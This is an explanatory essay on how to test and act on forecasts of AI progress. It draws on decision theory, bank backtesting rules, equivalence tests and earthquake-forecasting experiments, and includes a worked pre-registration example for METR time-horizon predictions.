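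Ben-Haim and Sniedovich also disagree about whether info-gap theory differs from ordinary worst-case planning. Ben-Haim says it does, because worst-case planners have to know what the worst case is. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), which compared three methods on a single problem, supports Sniedovich. Under fairly mild conditions, info-gap theory gives the same solution as a standard worst-case method that takes the width of the range as given. Info-gap theory also lets the planner vary the width and see when the plan fails.

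Recorded corrections to AI models give a rough guide to how much robustness is enough. For example, the successor to the AI 2027 model gave a date three to five years later than the original. The legislature's margin of 3 months is tiny compared with that shift. Even the graduate's 39 months is not clearly enough, because her choice goes wrong if the milestone comes much later than the model predicts, and most of the corrections moved the date later. One model's history is a small sample, but it is better evidence than intuition.

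### Whether to act on a flawed AI model

titotal listed technical faults in the AI 2027 model but objected most strongly to people "basing life decisions" on it. The model's range of dates was wide but still seriously understated the uncertainty, so titotal recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and advised against anything that could "blow up in your face" if the forecast is badly wrong. This advice is close to Ben-Haim's but doesn't use his formula.

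Michelle Ma, the reader who had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero, praised the critique but rejected this conclusion. Ma argued that people who ignore a bad model still act on some model, such as the assumption that staying in their current job is usually right. If the uncertainty is extreme, it includes a fair chance of AI that transforms society within our lifetimes, and most people are doing nothing about that. Ma considers them further from a robust plan than the few who overreact.

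Ma also doubted that good robust plans exist in AI governance. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years might go into state politics or seek influence with the current administration at once. Someone who expects it in thirty years might build up expertise first. A person who tries to do both may do neither well. The table uses invented scores for how useful each plan would be, and a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 stands in for the early case.

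| Plan | If it comes by the end of 2027 | If it comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Go into state policy now | 10 | 2 |
| Spend five years building expertise | 0 | 10 |
| Do some of each | 4 | 5 |

With these scores, going into policy has the highest average if the probability of the early date is above 44%, and building expertise has the highest if it is below. The mixed plan never has the highest average, but it is the only one that scores at least 4 in both cases. So a robust plan exists here, but it is mediocre, much as Ma feared. Someone who must avoid a very bad result should follow titotal and choose the mixed plan. Anyone trying to do the most good on average should instead choose between the other two, which requires a probability for the early date.

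This person also needs the estimate to be fairly accurate. The original AI 2027 model's 55% would have led them to go into state policy, while the corrected 30% would have led them to build expertise. An error of 25 percentage points was too large for a decision with a margin of 11 points. This is the kind of harm titotal was worried about.

Ma's other main argument is that the losses are unequal. Those who act early and are wrong may lose some savings, some credibility or a few years of a career. Failing to act when the early date is right could leave people unprepared for mass unemployment or for attacks with biological weapons. The changes Ma had found people making to their lives because of AI 2027 seemed like reasonable hedges, and none would do irreversible damage if AI came later.

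In the terms of the cost-loss model, Ma is claiming that α is low. If α is 0.05, a person should act on any probability above 5%, so the corrected figure of 30% could be six times too high without changing the decision. The bug in the AI 2027 code did not matter for such a person, but the AI 2027 model didn't matter much either, because anyone who already gave the early date more than a 5% chance would have acted without it. The model is most useful to people whose α is close to the probability in question, and they are also the people its errors can lead to the wrong decision.

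Only the part of the possible loss that the precaution would prevent counts. Mass unemployment would be an enormous loss, but one person's career change would prevent very little of it, so α may be much higher than the scale of the disaster suggests. A household that saves in case it loses its income is better protected, because the savings would cover much of its own loss.

Ma concedes that in governance the balance may go the other way, since policymakers can lose credibility by acting too early. How much they would lose is unknown, as it is for Roulston and Smith's villagers. Ma's point that inaction is also a bet seems right, and the cost-loss table already includes it by assigning a loss to never preparing. People therefore have to compare the options, but Ma's point doesn't show that acting on the early date is better.

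### When the event happens only once

The cost-loss model works best for choices that people face many times, because users have to count hits and false alarms to find H and F. If a model gives a yes-or-no warning about the first superhuman coder, its hit rate will end up as either 0 or 1, and users will learn little about the model from either result.

Even a fairly long record may not show whether the model is worth using. If the testing agency had counted its 100 AIs and found an H/F of 1.5, the 95% range would run from about 1.0 to 2.3. With α at 0.30 the agency needs 1.71, which falls within that range, so it still couldn't tell. To distinguish 1.5 from 1.71 with the same confidence, it would need more than a thousand AIs. Weather researchers at CAWCR, in Australia, warn that users who choose a threshold from past performance can get less value than they expected, either because the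 sample was too small or because conditions have changed. Small samples and changing conditions are both likely with AI.

The rule of preparing when p exceeds α still makes sense for a single occasion, but it assumes that p is reliable, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Meteorologists can check this and correct the probabilities if they are off, but nobody can do so for a single milestone.

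Someone who faces a choice only once also has no later chance to recover a loss. A road authority that grits on the wrong night will recover the money on other nights, but a company that goes bankrupt because it expected 2028 can't make up its loss by using later forecasts. Richardson's adjustment for risk-averse users allows for this if they can state how bad each outcome would be and these judgements do not change over time. Both conditions are hard to meet with AI. People disagree about what would be lost, and a government that acts on a forecast may change the date it was preparing for.

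A user can still work backwards from the decision by asking how wrong the 30% would have to be before they regretted relying on it. With an α of 0.1, the true probability would have to be below 10%, a third of the model's figure. With an α of 0.25, preparing would be a mistake even if the true probability were 24%.

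## Pass marks and their error rates

Under the testing agency's pass mark, a model failed if two or more of its four quarterly predictions fell outside the tolerance. Suppose a good model misses the tolerance 10% of the time and a bad one 40%. The good model will miss at least twice in four predictions 5% of the time, and the agency will then drop it. The bad model will miss at most once 48% of the time, and the agency will then keep it unless it does worse than the baseline. Dropping a model that is good enough is a *false rejection*, and keeping one that is not is a *false acceptance*. Anyone who specifies what they mean by a good model and a bad one can calculate both rates before the results come in, as bank regulators have done since the 1990s.

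### The Basel zones

Large banks may use their own models to work out how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Each day the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count the *exceptions*, the days on which the bank lost more than the model's figure, over 250 trading days, or about a year. This test dates from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation.

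An accurate model has 2.5 exceptions a year on average. If each day is independent of the others, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01<sup>k</sup> × 0.99<sup>250−k</sup>,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. This gives 8.1% for no exceptions and 6.7% for exactly five. Adding the probabilities for five, six, seven and so on gives 10.8%, which is how often a cut-off of five would reject an accurate model. To find the rate of false acceptance, we replace 0.01 with the exception rate of an inaccurate model and add up the probabilities below the cut-off. The table takes both rates from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

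| Reject at this many exceptions or more | Rejects an accurate model (limit holds on 99% of days) | Keeps a model that holds on 98% | Keeps a model that holds on 97% | Keeps a model that holds on 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

No cut-off does well in every column, and the differences between columns matter more than they seem to. If losses follow the normal curve, a limit that holds on 99% of days is nearly 25% higher than one that holds on 97%, so a model in the 97% column seriously understates the risk.

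The Committee therefore rejected a single cut-off and set up three zones: green for 0 to 4 exceptions, amber for 5 to 9, and red for 10 or more. Amber starts at the smallest number for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many exceptions or fewer. That chance is 89.22% for four exceptions and 95.88% for five. Red starts at ten, where the chance reaches 99.99%. Amber and red together include 10.8% of accurate models, rather than 5%, because the 95.88% includes cases with exactly five exceptions, which count as amber.

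Under the current rule, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the bank's capital requirement is scaled by a multiplier that depends on the zone. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also ban the model. The increases are meant to bring a faulty model back up to standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the limit holds on only 98% of days. If losses are normally distributed, raising the limit by about 13% would restore it to 99%, which matches the increase from 1.50 to 1.70. A day for which the bank cannot produce the figures counts as an exception, so missing data do not help it pass.

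The middle zone exists because both accurate and inaccurate models can plausibly have five to nine exceptions. Under the 1996 framework, a bank in this zone had to show that its model was sound to avoid a higher capital requirement, for example with separate results for each trading unit. The Basel Committee wrote that it had no interest in punishing banks merely for bad luck. A graded penalty also makes mistakes less harmful. If an accurate model has five exceptions through bad luck, the bank must hold some extra capital but can keep using the model.

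For individual trading desks the rule is harsher. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must stop using its model for this purpose and switch to a standard formula, much as the testing agency would go back to its baseline. This cut-off almost never rejects an accurate model, but taken alone it would keep a model whose limit holds on only 95% of days about half the time. (Desks must also pass a second count, at a lower loss limit.)

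### Fifteen predictions about AI

Users of a model of AI development can check it far fewer than 250 times a year. Suppose it makes 15 predictions, each with an 80% interval, a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. If the intervals are sound, three outcomes will fall outside them on average. Suppose a bad model's intervals contain the outcome only half the time.

That level of overconfidence is realistic. *Managerial miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey) collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from company executives over ten years, and the executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. For *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI. On a question about how well AI would do in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of the readers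 could turn out to be right.

The binomial formula, with 15 in place of 250, gives the error rates for each cut-off.

| Reject at this many misses or more | Rejects a sound model | Keeps one whose intervals hold 60% of the time | Keeps one whose intervals hold 50% | Keeps one whose intervals hold 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.4% | 21.7% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 40.3% | 15.1% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 1.8% | 61.0% | 30.4% | 5.0% |
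| 8 | 0.4% | 78.7% | 50.0% | 13.0% |

With a cut-off of seven misses, the user would rarely reject a sound model and would catch almost anyone as overconfident as the executives. But the user would have a 30% chance of keeping a model whose predictions hold half the time, and more than a 50% chance of keeping one whose predictions hold 60% of the time. To reduce the chances of rejecting a sound model and of keeping one whose predictions hold half the time to below 5% each, the user would need 28 independent predictions and a cut-off of ten misses.

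The user can also apply the Basel percentages to 15 predictions. Amber would then cover six to nine misses, and red would start at ten. The bad model would land in amber 70% of the time, so the user has to decide beforehand how to respond to an amber result. One option is to widen the intervals, much as Basel raises its multiplier. Six misses in 15 suggest that the intervals contain the outcome about 60% of the time. If the errors follow the normal curve, making the intervals about 50% wider would bring that back to 80%.

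### Choosing between the two errors

Lowering the cut-off from seven to six rejects another 4.3% of sound models and catches another 15.3% of bad ones. If sound and bad models are equally common, six is better unless a false rejection does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a false acceptance. If only one model in ten is bad, six is better only when a false acceptance does at least 2.5 times as much harm as a false rejection. The formula gives the error rates, but the user has to judge how harmful each error is and guess how common bad models are.

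The consequences of each error differ between users of the same model. Suppose the model predicts faster growth than the baseline. If the testing agency wrongly rejects the model, its tasks may be too easy for the next AI. If it wrongly keeps the model, it pays for tasks that are too hard. An agency with a low cost-loss ratio should worry more about false rejection and might choose a cut-off of seven. A company that has borrowed heavily based on the model's predictions should worry more about false acceptance and might choose a cut-off of five. Neither cut-off is more scientific, and a modeller who publishes only one makes this choice for every user.

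### When misses come together

All these rates are correct only if one miss does not make another more likely. The Basel Committee acknowledged in its 1996 framework that this assumption can fail. When markets suddenly become more volatile, a bank may have ten exceptions in a few weeks, all for the same reason. The Committee allowed supervisors to treat such cases differently, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

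Loan defaults normally share causes, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, calculated how this moves the zones for a bank that expects 1% of 250 loans to default. The yellow zone starts at five defaults if defaults are independent, at seven or eight if their correlation is low, and at 11 or 12 if it is high. Correlation can also change whether a forecast is rejected. In an example from *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, a bank expects ten defaults among 1,000 borrowers and gets 19. If defaults are independent, the probability of at least that many is 0.7%, so the bank's forecast looks wrong. With a correlation of 5%, the probability is 11.1%, which is too high to reject the forecast.

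Predictions about AI share causes too. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) assessed 15 quantitative predictions, seven of which were about computing power. If those seven always succeeded or failed together, the 15 would amount to nine separate predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that scores on mathematics and computer-use tests are quite strongly correlated with scores on coding tests, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of ability.

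A standard formula converts n correlated predictions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where r is the correlation between any two misses. Suppose r is 0.2. For a sound model, this means that one miss raises the chance that any other prediction misses from 20% to 36%. The 15 predictions are then worth about four. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because as n grows the result approaches 1/r, so even a thousand such predictions would be worth less than five.

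Both error rates rise if the miss rate varies from one batch of predictions to the next according to a beta distribution, which Tasche used in one of his approximations. A cut-off of seven then rejects a sound model 14% of the time instead of 1.8%, and keeps the model whose intervals hold half the time in 41% of cases instead of 30%. To get false rejections back below 5%, the user would have to raise the cut-off to ten, which would keep the bad model 67% of the time.

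The 0.2 is only an illustration, and a single year's predictions would hardly be enough to estimate r. A modeller can reduce the problem by choosing predictions that depend on different things, such as chip supply, test scores and company revenue. Six varied predictions might provide more evidence than fifteen about test scores.

### Showing that a model is close enough

Staying under the cut-off shows only that a model has not been rejected, and avoiding rejection is easy when there are few results. *Model validation using equivalence tests* (Robinson and Froese, 2004) criticised the usual tests in ecology on these grounds. They assumed that the model was acceptable and looked for evidence against it, so a weaker test was more likely to pass the model. But with enough data, a test for any difference at all will reject every model, including those good enough to use, because every model is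 at least slightly wrong. *Testing Simulation Models Using Frequentist Statistics* (Robinson, 2019) adds that such tests give no principled way to decide how large a difference is reasonable for the model's purpose.

*Equivalence testing* reverses the starting assumption. The user first fixes Δ, the smallest error that would matter, and assumes that the model's average error is at least that large in one direction or the other. The model passes only if the data are strong enough to reject both possibilities:

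- the average error is −Δ or lower
- the average error is +Δ or higher

Each possibility gets its own test, usually with a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting it. The overall risk is still 5%, as *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, because at most one of the two can be true. In practice, the model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for its average error lies between −Δ and +Δ. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) stresses that researchers must choose Δ before collecting data.

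The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which researchers tire some people out and want to show that this did not affect their mood. They set half a point on the mood scale as the smallest difference that matters, and observe a difference of 0.32. With 15 people in each group, the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so a difference that matters is still possible and the result is inconclusive. With 200 in each group and the same averages, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142, and the groups pass because all of it is within half a point of zero. An ordinary test on the larger groups also finds a real difference, so the researchers can conclude that the moods differed, but by too little to matter. Judging a model this way allows it to be both wrong and good enough, as Box's remark requires.

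Researchers have started to use the method on AIs. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set Δ at 5 percentage points to compare eight AIs that scored near the top of its scale. The next group scored 30 to 48 points lower, so a difference of 5 would hardly matter to someone choosing among the eight.

For the testing agency, Δ is a factor of two, or one doubling. Suppose METR's measurements average 0.4 doublings above the model's predictions, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. After four quarterly predictions, the 90% interval for the average error runs from −0.3 to 1.1 doublings. Because the interval extends past one doubling, the agency can't yet say that the model is close enough, even if all four predictions fell within the tolerance. After 12 predictions, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.7, so the model passes, although its predictions are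 clearly too low. Collecting 12 results takes three years, and the agency would need even longer if the errors are correlated.

Even then, the model has passed only a test of averages. With these numbers, about one prediction in six would still be off by more than a factor of two. *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* proposes a stricter test that also compares individual predictions with their outcomes.

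Foresters have used equivalence tests on real models for years. Froese and Robinson (2007) tested a model of tree growth used in the north-western United States. It failed their criteria for prediction, but its structure usually passed as a theory of how trees grow. It overestimated diameter growth by 14% and volume growth by only 2%. Paul, Radtke and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of allometric biomass models*, studied formulas that estimate a tree's weight from its measurements. Checking a formula against 15 trees or fewer often carried a 37–46% risk of wrongly accepting it for a new site or species. They recommend measuring at least 50 trees and testing whether predicted and measured weights differ by less than 25%, or whatever limit the user finds acceptable.

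The user can reverse the burden of proof for the 15 AI predictions too, by assuming that the intervals hold only half the time and accepting the model only if the results make that hard to believe. A model that bad has three or fewer misses only 1.8% of the time, so three is a suitable limit. Allowing four would raise the chance of accepting such a model to 5.9%. But a sound model has more than three misses 35% of the time. If the user also keeps the earlier rule of rejecting at seven, a model with four to six misses is neither accepted nor rejected, which happens to a sound model a third of the time.

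## Writing predictions and failure conditions down in advance

A pass mark's error rates hold only if nobody can change the test after seeing the results. Suppose a model's 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time, and its builder can judge each prediction by either of two independent measures of AI ability. If the builder always reports the more favourable measure, the intervals will appear to contain the outcome 75% of the time, close to the 80% expected of a sound model. *Pre-registration* means publishing the predictions and the rules for judging them before anyone knows the outcome, so the builder can't choose the measure afterwards.

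### What to fix

Jackson's *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction* gives an example of a complete *resolution criterion*, the exact rule, source and date for judging a prediction true or false. The example prediction is that an earthquake of magnitude 6.0 or more will occur during 1996, less than 20 km deep, inside a box of latitude and longitude that covers most of California. The magnitude will come from one named catalogue and the location from another, each in its latest version on 1 July 1997. All times are Greenwich Mean Time. Seismologists have several magnitude scales and catalogues, so without these details two people could disagree about whether an earthquake counted.

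A model of AI development needs the same precision about the quantity, the data source and the date. Its pre-registration should also contain five things that are missing from Jackson's example:

- an **interval** with a stated probability, because a single figure will nearly always be wrong by some amount
- a **baseline**, written as a number so that nobody can refit it later
- a **pass mark**
- a **fallback measure**, in case the data source closes or stops working
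- a **consequence**

### Predictions that rival models would not make

Jackson's prediction is precise, but it tests very little. Earthquakes that fit the description happen about 1.5 times a year. If they come at random, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e<sup>−1.5</sup>, or 78%, so the prediction would probably come true even if the theory behind it were worthless.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl called a prediction *risky* if it would probably fail unless the theory were at least roughly right. He complained that psychologists rarely made risky predictions. They usually predicted only that one group would score higher than another. Almost any two groups differ slightly, so with enough data such a prediction comes true about half the time regardless of the theory.

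In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl proposed a rough score for how much a result supports a theory:

(1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S).

A prediction can be scored as (1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S), where S is the width of the range of outcomes that seemed possible without the theory, I is the width of the range that the theory allows, and D is how far the outcome fell outside the theory's range. Suppose people think METR's time horizon could double anywhere from zero to four times next year, and it doubles 2.8 times. A model that predicted at least one doubling was right, but it scores only 0.25 because it allowed three-quarters of the possible range. A model that predicted 3 to 3.5 doublings was wrong, but it scores 0.83 because it allowed only an eighth of the range and missed by 0.2 doublings. By this measure, a narrow miss on a risky prediction can be better evidence for a model than a success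 on a safe one.

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a claim passes a *severe test* if the data agree with it and the results would very probably have fit the claim less well if it were false. In one of her examples, she checks whether she gained weight on a trip by using several scales, all of which correctly register an object of known weight. If none shows a gain, the claim that she gained almost nothing has passed a severe test, because the scales would have shown a real gain.

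Risky predictions are a weak test of a model if its builder publicises only the ones that succeed. Suppose a builder makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true even if the model is worthless. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 88%. Pre-registration helps because readers can see all 20 predictions, including the failures.

The severity of a test also depends on the exact claim. In the earlier example of 15 predictions with 80% intervals, a model that misses three has passed a severe test of the claim that its intervals contain the outcome more than half the time, because a model whose intervals did so only half the time would miss three or fewer in 1.8% of cases. The test is weaker for the claim that the intervals contain the outcome more than 60% of the time, because a model with a 60% rate would miss three or fewer in 9% of cases.

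### Whether commitment changes results

Some psychology journals offer *registered reports*, for which they review a study's plan and decide whether to publish the study before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared all 71 registered reports that had appeared in psychology by November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers, drawn at random from 633 journals by searching for a phrase about testing a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

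The 96% figure is hard to believe in any case. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that it clashes with the notoriously low statistical power of psychology studies, meaning their chance of detecting a real effect. With 50% power, researchers would get positive results only half the time even if all their hypotheses were true. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, describes the field as on an extraordinary winning streak. Either nearly all its theories are right or researchers leave out many of the failures.

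Advance commitment may not explain the whole gap between 96% and 44%, because the studies were not randomly assigned to a format. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and people often repeat a study because they doubt it. But even among the reports that tested new hypotheses, only about half had positive results. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they think are unlikely to be confirmed, since the journal will publish whatever the result. Scheel and colleagues conclude only that less selective publication and fewer false positives are a plausible part of the explanation.

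Ordinary pre-registration, without a journal's promise to publish, seems to have a smaller effect. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64% of pre-registered psychology papers and 79% of others. A promise to publish matters for AI forecasts too, because a group that posts predictions on its own website can still choose not to report the ones that fail. Someone outside the group should hold the predictions and publish the grades.

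### The Parkfield earthquake

Parkfield is a village on the San Andreas fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, or every 22 years on average. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, explained the pattern by assuming that stress builds up at a steady rate until the fault slips at a fixed limit. A smaller shock can set off the earthquake early, but it cannot come late. They treated 1934 as an early one and left it out. A straight line through the other five dates gave

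T = 1836.2 + 21.7 × n,

where T is the year and n is the earthquake's place in the series. For the seventh, T is early 1988. The 95% interval was 5.2 years either way, so they expected the earthquake before 1993.

Bakun and Lindh were much more cautious in a note at the end of the paper, where they wrote that the 95% interval meant very little with so few data. Another method gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by spring 1993, compared with 31% if earthquakes came at random at the average rate. A national council of experts endorsed the forecast, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) and California each spent $1 million on instruments.

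No such earthquake came before the window closed. How strongly this counts against the model depends on whether its forecast is taken to be 95% or 67%. If it was 95%, a miss had a 5% chance under the model and a 69% chance under the random baseline. This made a miss about 14 times as likely under the baseline, which is strong evidence against the model. If the forecast was 67%, a miss was only about twice as likely under the baseline. Jackson used the 95% figure but thought that a failure supported only weak conclusions, which seems right only for the 67% figure. He also noted that nobody had rigorously defined the predicted earthquake. By his figures, such an earthquake had a 37% chance of occurring at random in the ten-year window, so even a success would not have ruled out chance.

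The experts' council did not ask what a missed forecast would mean until mid-1992, a few months before the deadline. USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* concluded that the model was too simple and that the forecast should have included the probability that its assumptions were wrong. The seismologist Steven Ward told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the chance of an earthquake in the window had really been 32%, and that short series tend to look more regular than they are.

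The USGS working group still wanted to keep the instruments running. It put the chance of an earthquake at about 10% a year and thought Parkfield was the most likely place in the country to record one. Recording an earthquake up close had been a goal from the start, so the group didn't invent this purpose after the failure. On 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the window had closed, a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck in the middle of the instruments. They recorded it in unprecedented detail, but the recordings showed no obvious warning signs beforehand.

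Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that the 2004 earthquake was not a success for the forecast, because it came late, differed in character from the predicted one, and could easily have happened by chance. At the average rate, the chance of at least one earthquake between 1985 and the end of 2004 was 60%. They add that seismologists have since given the theory more adjustable parameters, which makes it harder to falsify.

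### Tests that nobody can adjust

Seismologists now have a stricter system. In 2006 a group in California began a five-year test of models that forecast how many earthquakes of each size would occur in each cell of a map. All the forecasts had to be submitted before 1 January that year. The test grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which covered more than 400 models and versions at four centres by 2018 (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018, *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*). Modellers and testers agree beforehand on the region, the data and the scoring. If a model's forecasts change over time, the centre installs its code and runs it automatically, so the modeller cannot adjust anything after the test starts.

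These tests have exposed apparent improvements that did not carry over to new earthquakes. Of the 2006 forecasts that included aftershocks, the best used a map of past small earthquakes. Other researchers then combined it with rival forecasts, fitting the combinations to the 31 earthquakes of the first five years. On those data, five combinations were significantly better than the original, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The best gained more than 0.5 units of information per earthquake, meaning it gave the earthquakes that occurred roughly 65% more probability. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) tested 16 combinations on the 40 earthquakes of the next ten years and found none significantly better than the original.

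A model can also pass one test and fail another. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reports on 27 models that produced over 50,000 next-day forecasts between 2007 and 2018. About 95% of the models were consistent with the sizes of the 597 earthquakes that followed, two-thirds with their locations, and a quarter with their number. Whether a model passed therefore depended on which of these the user needed to know.

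AI forecasters can copy the rules of earthquake forecasting experiments but can't match the amount of data. *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues) found that model rankings were stable enough to suggest that ten years is long enough to tell good models from bad ones, but few people planning for AI can wait that long.

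### Three objections

Rules fixed early may turn out to test the wrong thing. Japan's one-year earthquake forecasts became meaningless after the giant earthquake of March 2011, because its aftershocks swamped everything else. CSEP's standard tests also assume that earthquakes are independent, which is false when they cluster. Bayona and colleagues therefore added a test less sensitive to clusters and reported the old results next to the new ones. An AI modeller can do the same, provided that the original result is still reported. Jackson advises that when forecasts need updating, the updating rule should be fixed in advance too.

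Modellers might also choose easy predictions. Earthquakes cluster, so anyone who predicts another one nearby after each large shock will often be right. Luen (2008) describes how the statistician Philip Stark used this as a baseline, predicting another earthquake after each large one if a biased coin landed heads. A forecaster who does no better than this baseline has shown no insight. An equivalent baseline for AI might predict that each leading company's next AI will beat its last one on most tests. Modellers who must beat a strong baseline get no credit for easy predictions, and it also helps if the model's users or critics choose some of the questions.

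The objection most specific to AI is that a forecast can change what it forecasts. An early date for the Automated Coder might lead a government to slow AI development, or a company to speed up. Modellers can make the forecast conditional on there being no such intervention, but they then need a criterion for deciding whether one occurred, or they could use the condition to excuse any miss. They could also keep the forecast secret and publish only a digital fingerprint of the file, which would later let them prove what they had predicted. Secrecy would stop the forecast from influencing events, but it would also stop others from using it to plan.

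### A specimen

Suppose a model has METR's time horizon doubling in four months at the end of 2026, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The legislature from the earlier examples wants to know whether growth is really speeding up. If it is, the legislature should pass the simple bill, which takes 12 months. Otherwise it should pass the ambitious one, which takes 21 months. The entries are invented.

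| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To choose between the two bills in April 2029 |
| Quantity | Doublings of METR's 50% time horizon for the best publicly available AI, from 31 December 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Data source | Values on METR's website on 31 March 2029, including one for 31 December 2027, all from the same set of tasks |
| Judge and date | An auditor whom the legislature appoints before the test starts, on 1 April 2029 |
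| Prediction and interval | 8.7 doublings, with a 93% chance of 7.4 to 10.0 |
| Baseline | A doubling every four months, which gives 6 doublings |
| Pass mark | Fail: fewer than 7.4 doublings. Pass: 7.4 or more, with at least one more doubling in 2028 than in 2027. Otherwise: undecided |
| Fallback measure | Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, if METR lacks any of the values or calls one unreliable. Pass: the index rises at least 1.3 times as much in 2028 as in 2027. Otherwise: fail |
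| Condition | The test is void if, for three months or more, a law or treaty limits the computing power that US or Chinese companies may use to train AIs |
| Consequence | Pass: the simple bill. Fail: the legislature drops the model and passes the ambitious bill. Undecided: the ambitious bill, with a review after six months |

The test lasts two years because after one year the model predicts 3.4 doublings and the baseline 3.0, a difference that measurement error would hide. More than 10 doublings counts as a pass, because the legislature would want the simple bill in that case too.

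Comparing the two years reduces the risk of mistaking steady growth that is faster than the baseline for acceleration. Suppose METR's error for each AI has a standard deviation of half a doubling. If the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months without speeding up, it will appear to reach 7.4 doublings 22% of the time, but it will meet both conditions only 5% of the time. The tradeoff is that a sound model will end up undecided 22% of the time and fail 3% of the time.

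The dates and the baseline were easy to fill in, but the fallback measure was the hardest part. If the model is right, the time horizon will grow more than 400-fold in two years. Starting from 16 hours, the level above which METR called its measurements unreliable in May 2026, it would reach about 6,600 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Nobody can time a person on a three-year task during a two-year test, so METR would have to estimate the length, and the auditor would probably have to use the fallback. The fallback's cutoff of 1.3 lies between the baseline's ratio of 1 and the model's ratio of nearly 1.6. It assumes that a point on the index represents the same number of doublings in both years, and there is little evidence for that.

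The condition was nearly as hard to write. As written, it doesn't cover a voluntary pause by the leading companies or a shortage of chips, so either could make a sound model fail. If it covered every cause of delay, the model's builders could use it to explain away almost any wrong prediction.

The pass mark assumes that METR's error is half a doubling, which is a guess. If the error is actually a whole doubling, a sound model will fail 18% of the time instead of 3%. The specimen also tests only whether growth speeds up, not how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs, so a model could pass and still give the wrong date for that milestone.

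## What graded predictions about AI have shown

AI 2027 gave dates and numbers that anyone could check later. In February 2026, its writers graded the scenario's 2025 predictions and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August they raised that estimate to 70–90%. Users could not tell from either figure whether to stop relying on the scenario, because nobody had set a minimum pace in advance.

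### The pace of progress

The AI Futures Project scores each prediction in its scenario with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means a quantity is changing as fast as in the scenario, and 2 means twice as fast. If something predicted to take six months takes a year, the multiplier is 0.5.

The scenario most clearly overestimated coding scores in 2025. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In the scenario, the best AI's score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace.

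The group judged most of the scenario's descriptions of events to be on pace too, though some were easy to predict. One passage describes companies training AIs to follow a written specification, which they were already doing when the scenario came out. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group now puts the lead among the top US companies at two months or less.

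### One record, several scores

The 65% summarises results between 58% and 66%, which the group got by combining the predictions within each category and then combining the categories. The 15 individual predictions have a higher mean (75%) and median (84%) because seven of them were about computing power. The group prefers to score by category because its main uncertainty is how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, and it can track capabilities directly. That is a good reason, and it led to a lower score, but a less scrupulous forecaster with the same record could have found a reason to report 84%.

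For METR's time horizon at 80% success, the multiplier is 0.66 when METR's measurements are compared with the mistaken curve on the AI 2027 website, and 1.04 when they are compared with a typical run of the timelines model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The second figure is the right one for judging the model, but it comes from an easy test, because after one year the model's accelerating curve is still close to steady growth.

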